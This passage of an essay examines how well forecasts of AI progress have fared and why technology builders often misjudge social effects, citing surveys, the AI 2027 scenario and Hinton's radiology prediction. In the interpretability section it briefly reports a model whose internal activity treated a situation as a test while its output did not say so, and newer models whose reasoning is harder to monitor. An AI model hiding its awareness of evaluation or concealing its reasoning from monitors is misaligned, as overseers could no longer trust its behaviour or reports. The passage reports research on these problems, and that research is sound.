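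A third method starts from computing power. The modeller estimates how much computing it would take to train AGI, then projects how quickly chips, spending and algorithms will improve. Suppose AGI needs 10,000 times the effective computing power of today's largest training run, and this power grows tenfold a year. AGI would then arrive in four years. If it needs 100 million times the power of today's largest run, it would take eight. Models of this type now put AGI in the 2030s. Sarma and colleagues think trends in computing power have predictive value, because they follow from the economics of hardware. The estimate of how much computing AGI needs is the weak point, since nobody knows what ability a given amount of computing will produce.

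The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether argument could bring people's forecasts closer together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 included 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records on questions such as elections and wars) and 80 experts on AI and other dangers. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and the median AI expert gave it 3%, a gap that months of discussion barely narrowed.

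Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions have since been resolved. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups were badly wrong, but the experts slightly less so, with a Brier score of 0.84 against the superforecasters' 0.95, where 0 is a perfect forecast and 1 is the worst possible.

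The institute now surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters in regular waves. In the first wave, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives the experts' median for a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030 as 20%. AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, so the 20% forecast scores 0.64. About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts, which an average doesn't show.

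One widely quoted result from the panel is less reliable. *Introducing LEAP*, the launch announcement, gives a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks, and a 28% chance of slow progress. A reader who checked the full report argued that the institute had misreported what the answers meant.

For the fifth wave, published in February 2026, the institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own forecasting test. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complains that the institute's blog post left out nuance from the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that by November, AI forecasters equalled or beat the best people on the test.

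### Who expected too little

The best comparison of different groups' forecasts is in Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which covers the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but assuming that their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have worked well.

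| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, difficult programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
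| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: nothing large yet | Nothing large yet |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, but his forecasts in the first two rows were still far off. The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered another of Grace's surveys, and their median date for AI solving something like a Millennium problem was about 2054. AI did it 28 years earlier. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, which scores 0.86.

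Todd gives two reasons for the misses. AI began improving faster in 2024, and many forecasters, unsure whether this would last, picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. They also misjudged how scores rise. When a score is low, going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a tiny gain may be a sign of a much larger one to come.

These misses aren't independent, since a single trend that moved faster than expected could have caused most of them. They are better evidence that forecasters misjudged that trend than that forecasters always underestimate AI. Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, also chose which forecasts to score.

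Forecasters did better in an earlier check, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which compared the median answers to a survey with results at the end of 2025. The respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, they expected 62% and the result was 82%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix real software, they expected 88% and the result was 81%. Their benchmark forecasts were therefore not consistently too high or too low, although their forecast of AI companies' revenue was only about half the actual figure.

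Older predictions, unlike recent ones, mostly expected too much. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists both, along with a 1958 forecast by Simon and Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which in fact took 39. A collection of failures can't show how often people were right, but it does show that AI forecasters haven't always expected too little.

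### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it gives dates and numbers. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, published their own assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared how long each change took with how long the scenario had allowed. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had the leading company reach $500 billion two months later, in June, but OpenAI took until October, so its valuation rose about a third as fast as predicted.

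The AI 2027 forecasters later estimated that progress across all the categories was at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. AI scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. Revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The scenario also correctly predicted that AI agents would appear in 2025, that they would be unreliable and that most people wouldn't use them.

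The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first so that computing power wouldn't dominate. Counting every prediction equally would have given 75%. A graph of coding ability they had published also contained an error. AI improved at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind it.

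Later data raised the estimate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives estimates of the pace of about 75% in July and 70–90% in August. Revenue, meanwhile, had overtaken the scenario. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion the scenario gave the largest company in September 2026.

Authors may grade their own predictions generously, though in this case they reported that progress was behind their forecast. An outside project, *AI 2027 Tracker*, also follows the predictions, but it partly relies on the authors' grades, so its assessments aren't fully independent. In an earlier scenario, written in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo correctly predicted $100 million training runs, American limits on chip exports and models that reason step by step.

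The authors' own dates have moved a good deal. The forecasting company FutureSearch, whose staff studied the scenario's models before publication and expected slower progress, notes that several of the authors drifted towards its view during 2025. In 2026 they moved back:

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | AI that fully automates coding | 2029 | Early 2030s |
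| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | The same | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human researchers | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) list the reasons for the April change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. New models handled longer coding tasks than the three had expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the bar for full automation from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year.

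The November change was larger, because replacing researchers is harder than automating coding. It came mainly from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this below 4%. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

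Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, and so is publishing the old ones. But the new date relies heavily on a single estimate that METR itself considers uncertain. The forecasters also say they rushed the post out and may have made modelling errors, and they hadn't settled why their model had been wrong. Lifland's August forecast better shows how little anyone knows. He gave a 10% chance that AI would automate coding by June 2027 and a 10% chance that this would happen after October 2070 or not at all.

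Others also revised their forecasts. Later in November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

### Forecasts about society erred in both directions

Forecasters have underestimated what AI can do and how much money it makes, but often overestimated how soon it would replace people. The best-known case is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), an opinion piece for a conservative website, reports that Hinton has admitted the mistake. AI did become good at reading many scans, but radiologists also carry out procedures and advise other doctors, and hospitals kept hiring them.

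A forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 failed in a similar way. The agents existed, but few employers could rely on them. Both forecasters assumed that a capability would affect jobs as soon as it existed.

Most forecasters, however, underestimated how much of their work people would use AI for in 2025 and how fast revenue would grow. The most accurate forecast for 2025 and 2026 would have been fast technical progress, fairly fast adoption and almost no visible effect on national employment.

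Forecasters who expected little change in GDP or employment were right, but this was easy to predict because AI helped with only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. The expert panel's harder predictions can be checked at the end of 2030. The median expert expects generative AI to help with 18% of American working hours by then, while the public expects 10%. The median expert also expects driverless cars to make 20% of ride-hailing trips, up from 0.27% in late 2024, while the public expects 12%. If white-collar employment grows by 2%, as experts expect, predictions of a collapse will clearly have been wrong.

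Two forecasts overestimated how far the leading AI developers would pull ahead of their rivals. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company's rivals would be three to nine months behind, but the AI Futures Project later estimated the gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead over open models. A scorecard published two years later marks this as wrong, because Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind.

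### Why skill over one year may not last for ten

Small errors in a forecast's growth rate compound over time. In early 2026 Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for the length of coding tasks AI can handle, from 5.5 months to 4. Over one year, the length grows about 4.5-fold at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster one. Over five years, the figures are about 1,900-fold and 33,000-fold. A forecaster who used the wrong rate could still look reasonable after one year but be wrong by a factor of 17 after five.

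Long-range questions also require different knowledge. Someone can predict next year's benchmark score by extending a trend, but to predict life after AGI they need to know how employers, voters and armies would respond to something that has never existed. Superforecasters often predict politics well by starting from how often similar events happened in the past, which favours the status quo. That habit probably hurt them on AI, where the past was a poor guide. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-range questions, it found no clear link between how accurate people had been and how worried they were about extinction, so the record doesn't show which side to trust on that risk.

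Another problem is that someone who predicts the effects of AGI in 2040 may have no chance to learn from their mistakes, as election forecasters can within months. AI forecasters have the same limitation. Alexander writes that they match top human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers still have to find out how quickly this skill declines on other kinds of questions.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

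A forecast about AI, unlike one about the weather, can affect the outcome it predicts. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Chipmakers later planned their research around this prediction, which helped make it true. Similarly, investors who believe AGI is near pay for more data centres, and governments that believe it are more likely to race to build it.

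A warning can prevent what it predicts, and afterwards it can look the same as a false alarm. If Lifland and colleagues persuade governments to slow AI down, AI won't replace human researchers in 2027, and a careless scorer would count their forecast as a failure.

Forecasters also influence one another. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI's help to programmers was growing more slowly than the data alone suggested, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift to earlier dates is more convincing because several independent methods show it. That argument is reasonable when the methods are a survey and a model of computing power, but much weaker when the forecasters have read the same METR report and one another's blogs.

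Forecasters can reduce the first problem by attaching a condition. The AI Futures Project's November dates assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The condition makes the forecast fairer but harder to score, because if a slowdown happens, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. It also lets the forecaster blame almost any delay on a new regulation or a cautious company. To prevent this, the forecaster has to define a slowdown in advance, for example as a law that stops the leading companies from training stronger models for at least six months.

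## Why builders of a technology may misjudge its consequences

Nobody can fully check a forecast of life after AGI until AGI exists, so many people turn to those who build AI. These builders know a great deal about what their systems can do, but the consequences also depend on customers, other inventions, laws and politics, which builders of earlier technologies often misjudged.

### Other people find many of the uses

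Guglielmo Marconi, who invented the radio, expected shipping companies, newspapers and navies to use it to send private messages where no wire could reach, and didn't think of broadcasting. The economist Nathan Rosenberg collects many such cases in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996). Alexander Graham Bell titled his 1876 telephone patent "Improvements in Telegraphy". When Bell Labs announced the transistor in 1948, the *New York Times* reported it in a column of radio news and suggested it might improve hearing aids. In 1956 Howard Aiken, a pioneer of the computer, said it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine for solving equations also suited a department store's billing.

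New technologies are often so primitive at first that their later uses are hard to imagine. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, had 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long. Thomas Watson Sr, the head of IBM, saw no large market for computers in the late 1940s, and Rosenberg thinks he wasn't far wrong about machines like ENIAC. But Watson failed to foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become. Engineers can also underestimate how much a technology will improve. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called gas turbines impractical for aircraft because they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, but within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

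Nearly all these people expected too little, so their mistakes don't support the common complaint that AI developers exaggerate. AI developers already expect their models to improve enormously, so they are unlikely to repeat Watson's mistake and more likely to repeat Marconi's. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 as a "research preview", and its popularity surprised the company's staff.

AI companies have an advantage over Marconi because they can see within days how customers use a new model. Korinek and colleagues used such usage records in their economic scenarios. But these records show only present uses, just as a study of radio traffic in 1910 would have found messages between ships and no music.

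### An invention may need other inventions

The patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first refused to patent the laser. They said light had never mattered to communications, so the laser had little to do with the company's business. In Rosenberg's view, they would have needed some idea of fibre optics to see its importance, and in the early 1960s optical fibre was still too crude to carry telephone calls. In 1966 the best transatlantic cable carried 138 conversations at once. The first fibre-optic one carried 40,000 in 1988, and a few years later new cables could carry nearly 1.5 million.

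Computers depended on other inventions too. Airlines now save more than $1 billion a year in fuel by using computers to choose better flight paths, but this became possible only when weather satellites could track high-altitude winds. A technology can also depend on a new way of organising work, as electric power did in factories.

An AI developer may know when its next model will be ready, but the model's effects also depend on the people who build power stations and decide what health insurers pay for. AI may need less outside help than the laser did, because it could help to install itself and might invent some of the other technology it needs.

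A reader can judge a builder's prediction by asking what else has to exist first and who controls it. A prediction that AI will find most serious flaws in a company's software by 2028 depends mainly on the model and the programmers who install the repairs. A prediction that AI will cure most cancers by 2035 also depends on laboratories, patients, regulators and insurers, so the developer's knowledge covers much less of it.

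### Some effects depend on choices nobody has made yet

The same radio technology produced different industries in different countries. In the 1920s the United States let private stations pay for their programmes with advertising, while Britain gave broadcasting to the BBC and charged listeners a licence fee. An engineer who understood every part of a transmitter couldn't have predicted either arrangement from the equipment.

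Amodei (2026) applies this idea to the dangers of AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the risk of disaster depends heavily on what developers and governments do, and rejects the view that it is fixed like the odds in a roll of dice.

If he is right, any single figure for the risk includes a political forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% if companies proceed carefully and 30% if they race, and thinks the two courses are equally likely. The overall risk is then 16%. If the chance of a race is really 80%, the risk is about 24%, even though the technology is the same. The developer may have special expertise in estimating the 2% and the 30%, but a historian or diplomat might estimate the chance of a race better.

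People can forecast choices that haven't been made yet, as they do with some success for elections. Builders of AI make some of the relevant choices themselves, so they can sometimes predict them better than outsiders can. The head of a company knows whether it plans to publish its next model's weights, but will find it much harder to predict how rivals and governments will respond.

### How a forecast about scans became a forecast about jobs

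Knowing how a device works is a different skill from knowing what people will pay for. Marconi understood radio far better than David Sarnoff, who had little education, but Sarnoff was the one who imagined it bringing music and news into every home. The supersonic airliner Concorde was an engineering success, but it cost British and French taxpayers several billion dollars.

The best-known example in AI is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He told a conference in Toronto that it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than people within five years, or ten at most. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet.

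When the ten years ended in 2026, American hospitals were short of radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number working in the United States had grown by about 10%. In May 2026 there were 7,469 advertised vacancies, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025.

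Hinton was partly right about the technology. CheXNet, a model released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. American hospitals could choose from only 25 approved AI products for radiology in 2016, whereas regulators approved 253 new ones in a single recent year, as Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) reports. But to get from better image reading to fewer radiologists, Hinton also had to assume several other things. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of Mousa's article, has figures for some of them:

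| Assumption | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A model that does well in tests will do well in any hospital | Accuracy fell by up to 20 percentage points in other hospitals | Slashdot |
| Radiologists mostly read images | Reading images took 36% of their time; they also talked to patients, taught and did administrative work | Slashdot |
| Hospitals can let AI make the final decision | The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay only if a licensed doctor does the final reading | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
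| Someone will accept liability for the AI's mistakes | It remains unclear who would be responsible for a missed diagnosis | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Demand won't grow enough to offset the time saved | An ageing population and wider health insurance increased demand | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

The 36% figure shows how much difference the second and last assumptions make. If AI did all the image reading and nothing else changed, hospitals could do the same work with 64% as many radiologists. But if demand for all radiologists' services grew by 56%, hospitals would need about as many radiologists as before (1.56 × 0.64 ≈ 1). Forecasting employment therefore requires estimating demand, which an expert in neural networks has no special ability to do.

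Researchers still disagree about how demand has changed. A 2026 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, led by the economist David Cutler, argued that the United States had managed without more radiologists because people were having fewer scans. The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute replied that the article relied on data from 2003 to 2016, and that CT and MRI scans had since increased substantially (Gonzalez, 2026, *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce*). Scans also wait longer to be read than they did a decade ago. Radiologists' main professional body founded the institute, so the institute has an interest in the answer, but its data are more recent. If demand has grown this much, AI may already be saving a good deal of labour without reducing the number of jobs.

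In 2025 Hinton said he had meant only image analysis and now expected radiologists to work with AI. That narrower forecast is much more reasonable, but a medical student who followed the original advice would have given up a secure and very well-paid career.

Some hospital managers think Hinton was simply early. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him but argues that AI isn't ready to replace radiologists on any meaningful scale.

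People also cite the case for claims it doesn't support. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Patrick O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) illustrates Hinton's error with the San Francisco Bay Area's shortage of about 600 radiologic technologists. Technologists operate the scanners, whereas Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret the results. The paper also suggests that AI may be taking over the routine work on which beginners learn. That is a reasonable worry in many occupations, but American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025.

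The case also doesn't show that jobs would survive AGI. The AI of 2016–2026 could do one part of a radiologist's work, and people still did the rest. AGI could by definition do most or all of the intellectual work, including advising other doctors. The legal obstacles would remain, but hospitals and insurers would have much more to gain from removing them.

### Developers discover what a model can do by testing it

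It is harder to explain how an AI model works than why a bridge stands up, because someone chose each part of the bridge for a reason. Nobody writes the part of a model that translates French or finds security flaws. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores improve. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* says of such models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

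Companies therefore find out what a model can do after they have trained it, by running benchmarks, giving it tools and long tasks, and asking specialists to look for dangerous abilities. Success shows that the model has an ability, but failure may only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic questions for one of OpenAI's models, which raised its accuracy on one set of problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. The model already had the ability, and people outside the company found a way to bring it out. Such discoveries can come years after training, according to a 2021 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026).

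Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model. For years Anthropic's team aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking the network into parts and describing how they work together. This has proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now concentrates on research that could improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

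Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable substitute. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a promising tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. One network turns the activity into a description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Researchers train both until the reconstruction is close. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Because the training doesn't directly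 reward true descriptions, the team checked the tool's findings with other methods. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a main defence.

Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding neural networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that earlier researchers blamed the networks for problems that came from flawed designs and weak tools. He thinks researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of internal numbers. His employer, Goodfire, works on interpretability. The most advanced companies keep their designs secret, so outsiders can't easily check whether his claim holds for their models.

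People can sometimes predict what something will do without fully understanding how it works. Doctors could predict aspirin's effect on a headache for most of a century before researchers established that it also reduces heart attacks. AI is harder to predict because developers keep releasing new models and giving them new kinds of work, so earlier tests may not apply. Outsiders have the same difficulty, and they usually have less access to the models and get it later. Poor understanding of AI is therefore a reason to trust everyone's forecasts less, but it doesn't justify preferring an outsider's view of what the next model will do.

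### Why the effects may become clear too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol is an example. American companies began selling it in 1923, and by 1925 the public health experts Alice Hamilton and Yandell Henderson were warning that it could poison the public. They couldn't prove how much harm small doses would do, so they failed to persuade the government to act while a change would still have been cheap. Over the next decades manufacturers designed engines around the fuel, and the United States didn't complete its ban for road vehicles until 1996.

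AI only partly fits Collingridge's dilemma. A company can replace a faulty model in a day, which carmakers could never do with millions of engines. But it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and an office that has dismissed its claims assessors can't simply switch its AI off. If AI improves very quickly, there may also be much less time between the first clear evidence of harm and when people depend on the system. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that people can easily reverse if they turn out to be wrong.

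### When a builder saw what was coming

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a London newspaper and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each neutron that strikes an atom releases more neutrons to strike others. He realised it could produce a bomb, and in 1936 he assigned a patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Other scientists discovered fission, the reaction that made the bomb possible, more than two years later.

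Both men were leading experts in the same field, so Rutherford's mistake isn't a reason to ignore experts. Szilard was also right about an explosion, a kind of consequence that follows directly from the physics and doesn't depend on customers or new laws. He had much less influence over what governments did with the weapon. In July 1945 he organised a petition asking President Truman not to use it on Japan without first giving the country a chance to surrender. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan that August.

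By the same reasoning, AI developers deserve the most attention when they warn about direct effects, such as a model breaking into a bank's computers or helping someone make a pathogen. Their views on unemployment in 2035 need more support from other fields.

Rutherford's remark is famous because it was wrong, and lists of expert blunders leave out thousands of forgettable predictions that came true. If 1,000 builders each made ten predictions and 95% came true, there would still be 500 failures to list. Rosenberg admits that his evidence is "anecdotal", though he chose cases for their economic importance. The errors also go in both directions. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* agrees that forecasts are generally too optimistic, but points out that computers and mobile phones did better than even some of their inventors and promoters expected.

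### What systematic reviews of old forecasts found

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) checked many predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Technical expertise made little difference to accuracy at best, and expertise in the particular field made none. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

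In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that eight experts rated about 45% of the forecasts as accurate overall, but about 80% of those on computers and communications. The best forecasts included widespread business use of computers and cheap worldwide communication, while the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

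Kahn and Wiener were far more confident than that. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concludes that they probably expected 90–95% of the list to come true, though he notes that their wording is ambiguous. If they had given every item a 90% chance, their Brier score would have been 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving every item 50%.

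A later study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), found that only two of the nine features it tested significantly affected a forecast's accuracy. Forecasts that used numerical methods were more accurate than those that didn't, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Expert forecasts were best for predicting whether something would happen, and numerical methods were best for predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than others. Predicted dates were too early about as often as they were too late.

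The original study covered 310 forecasts, and a follow-up covered 1,055. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that six of the eight methods in the follow-up did better than random guessing. Random guessing is a low standard, and both studies had to leave out predictions too vague to check.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) looked at predictions made at least ten years ahead, on subjects from farming to population. It counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30% of the predicted time, so a 2026 forecast of AGI in 2036 would be correct if AGI arrived between 2033 and 2039. Of 761 forecasts specific enough to check, Mullins's team could verify 435. Those based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and economic forecasts were the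 least accurate.

Trends can still mislead people who extend them too freely. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu graded the predictions of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who relies heavily on exponential trends, as 7% accurate. Kurzweil had given himself 86% in 2010. The gap shows how much a forecaster's score can depend on who grades the predictions and how strictly.

None of these reviews covers anything like AGI, and the number of correct predictions means little unless we know how difficult they were. But Wise and Mullins both found that forecasters did worst on social or economic questions, and Albright found, as did Fye and colleagues, that they did best on computers. An AI developer who extends a trend to predict next year's benchmark scores is therefore making the kind of forecast that has usually done well. The same developer's prediction of unemployment in 2040 is long-range, economic and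 probably based on opinion, so the developer's technical skill adds little to its credibility.

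## Weighing what AI company leaders and staff say

Insiders, meaning people who lead, work at or recently left a company building the most capable AI models, have private information as well as technical skill. They see new models before the public does and use AI agents more heavily than almost anyone. Many also have money and careers at stake. Readers therefore have to work out which of their claims draw on that private information and which are ordinary opinions.

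### What three company leaders expect

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) covers the dangers he mostly left out of *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines that essay's "country of geniuses", made up of 50 million AIs, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, and asks what a national security adviser should fear. His five answers are the AIs' own aims, terrorists who get their help, a government or company that uses them to seize power, mass unemployment, and upheaval from so much new technology at once. He thinks people have good odds of overcoming these dangers if they act carefully.

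His argument about jobs is the most detailed. When machines took over farm work, farmers could move to factories. Amodei doubts that office workers will have a similar alternative, because AI is improving faster than people can retrain. Entry-level jobs in law, finance and consulting also require similar general abilities, so an AI that replaces beginners in one field can soon replace them in the others. People usually keep the parts of a job that a machine does badly, but AI developers look for those weaknesses and train the next model to fix them, often within months. He fears some people could form an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass".

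Amodei also writes that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", and that AI may not advance nearly as fast as he imagines. Elsewhere in the essay he sounds much surer, writing that if the present trend continues, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at essentially everything. He expresses nearly all his doubt about timing with the word "if", which people can easily drop when they repeat the claim. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

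Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected similar technology to have gentler effects. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, he predicted "whole classes of jobs going away" but thought the world would get rich so quickly that governments could consider policies they could never afford before. He expected people to find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution, partly because people care about other people and not much about machines. He also wrote, "We do not know how far beyond human-level intelligence we can go."

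By December 2026 Altman sounded more worried. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports on a podcast in which he found it "hard to have a strong intuition" about what models much smarter than people could do, or how quickly. He also said his confidence that a company could start full recursive self-improvement without harming people was "not super-high", and he wanted governments to set limits. In the same interview he predicted nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold, but he is in a poor position to promise particular inventions if he can't tell whether an advance will take a hundred years or a thousand.

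Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has usually given later dates for AGI than Amodei. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at about 50%. He thought coding and mathematics were easier to automate because software can check the answers, whereas a chemist or physicist may have to run an experiment to test an idea. He also said that after AGI the labour market would be in uncharted territory.

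All three men run companies with very strong models and can see similar trends in their results. Altman and Amodei disagree about whether people who lose their jobs will find others, a question that model test scores can't settle. Hassabis and Amodei disagree about how far success in mathematics will carry over to science, and later models could show who is right. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, had access to much of the same evidence and concluded that language models would never reach human-level intelligence. He left to start a company that uses a different approach, so he also has a financial interest in being right.

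### Why some staff left

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for AGI, left that October and wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading company, nor the world was ready for it. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned, warning that the world was in peril from AI and several other connected crises.

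Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, gave the strongest evidence of sincerity. When he left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He refused, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists revealed it, and let him keep the shares.

Someone who gives up that much almost certainly believes what they are saying but could still be mistaken. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly, since someone who left in 2024 never saw the internal models of 2026. What they do next can help show what they object to. Leike joined Anthropic, which builds the same kind of system, so his complaint was about OpenAI's conduct and not about building advanced AI.

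### How staff and the public differ

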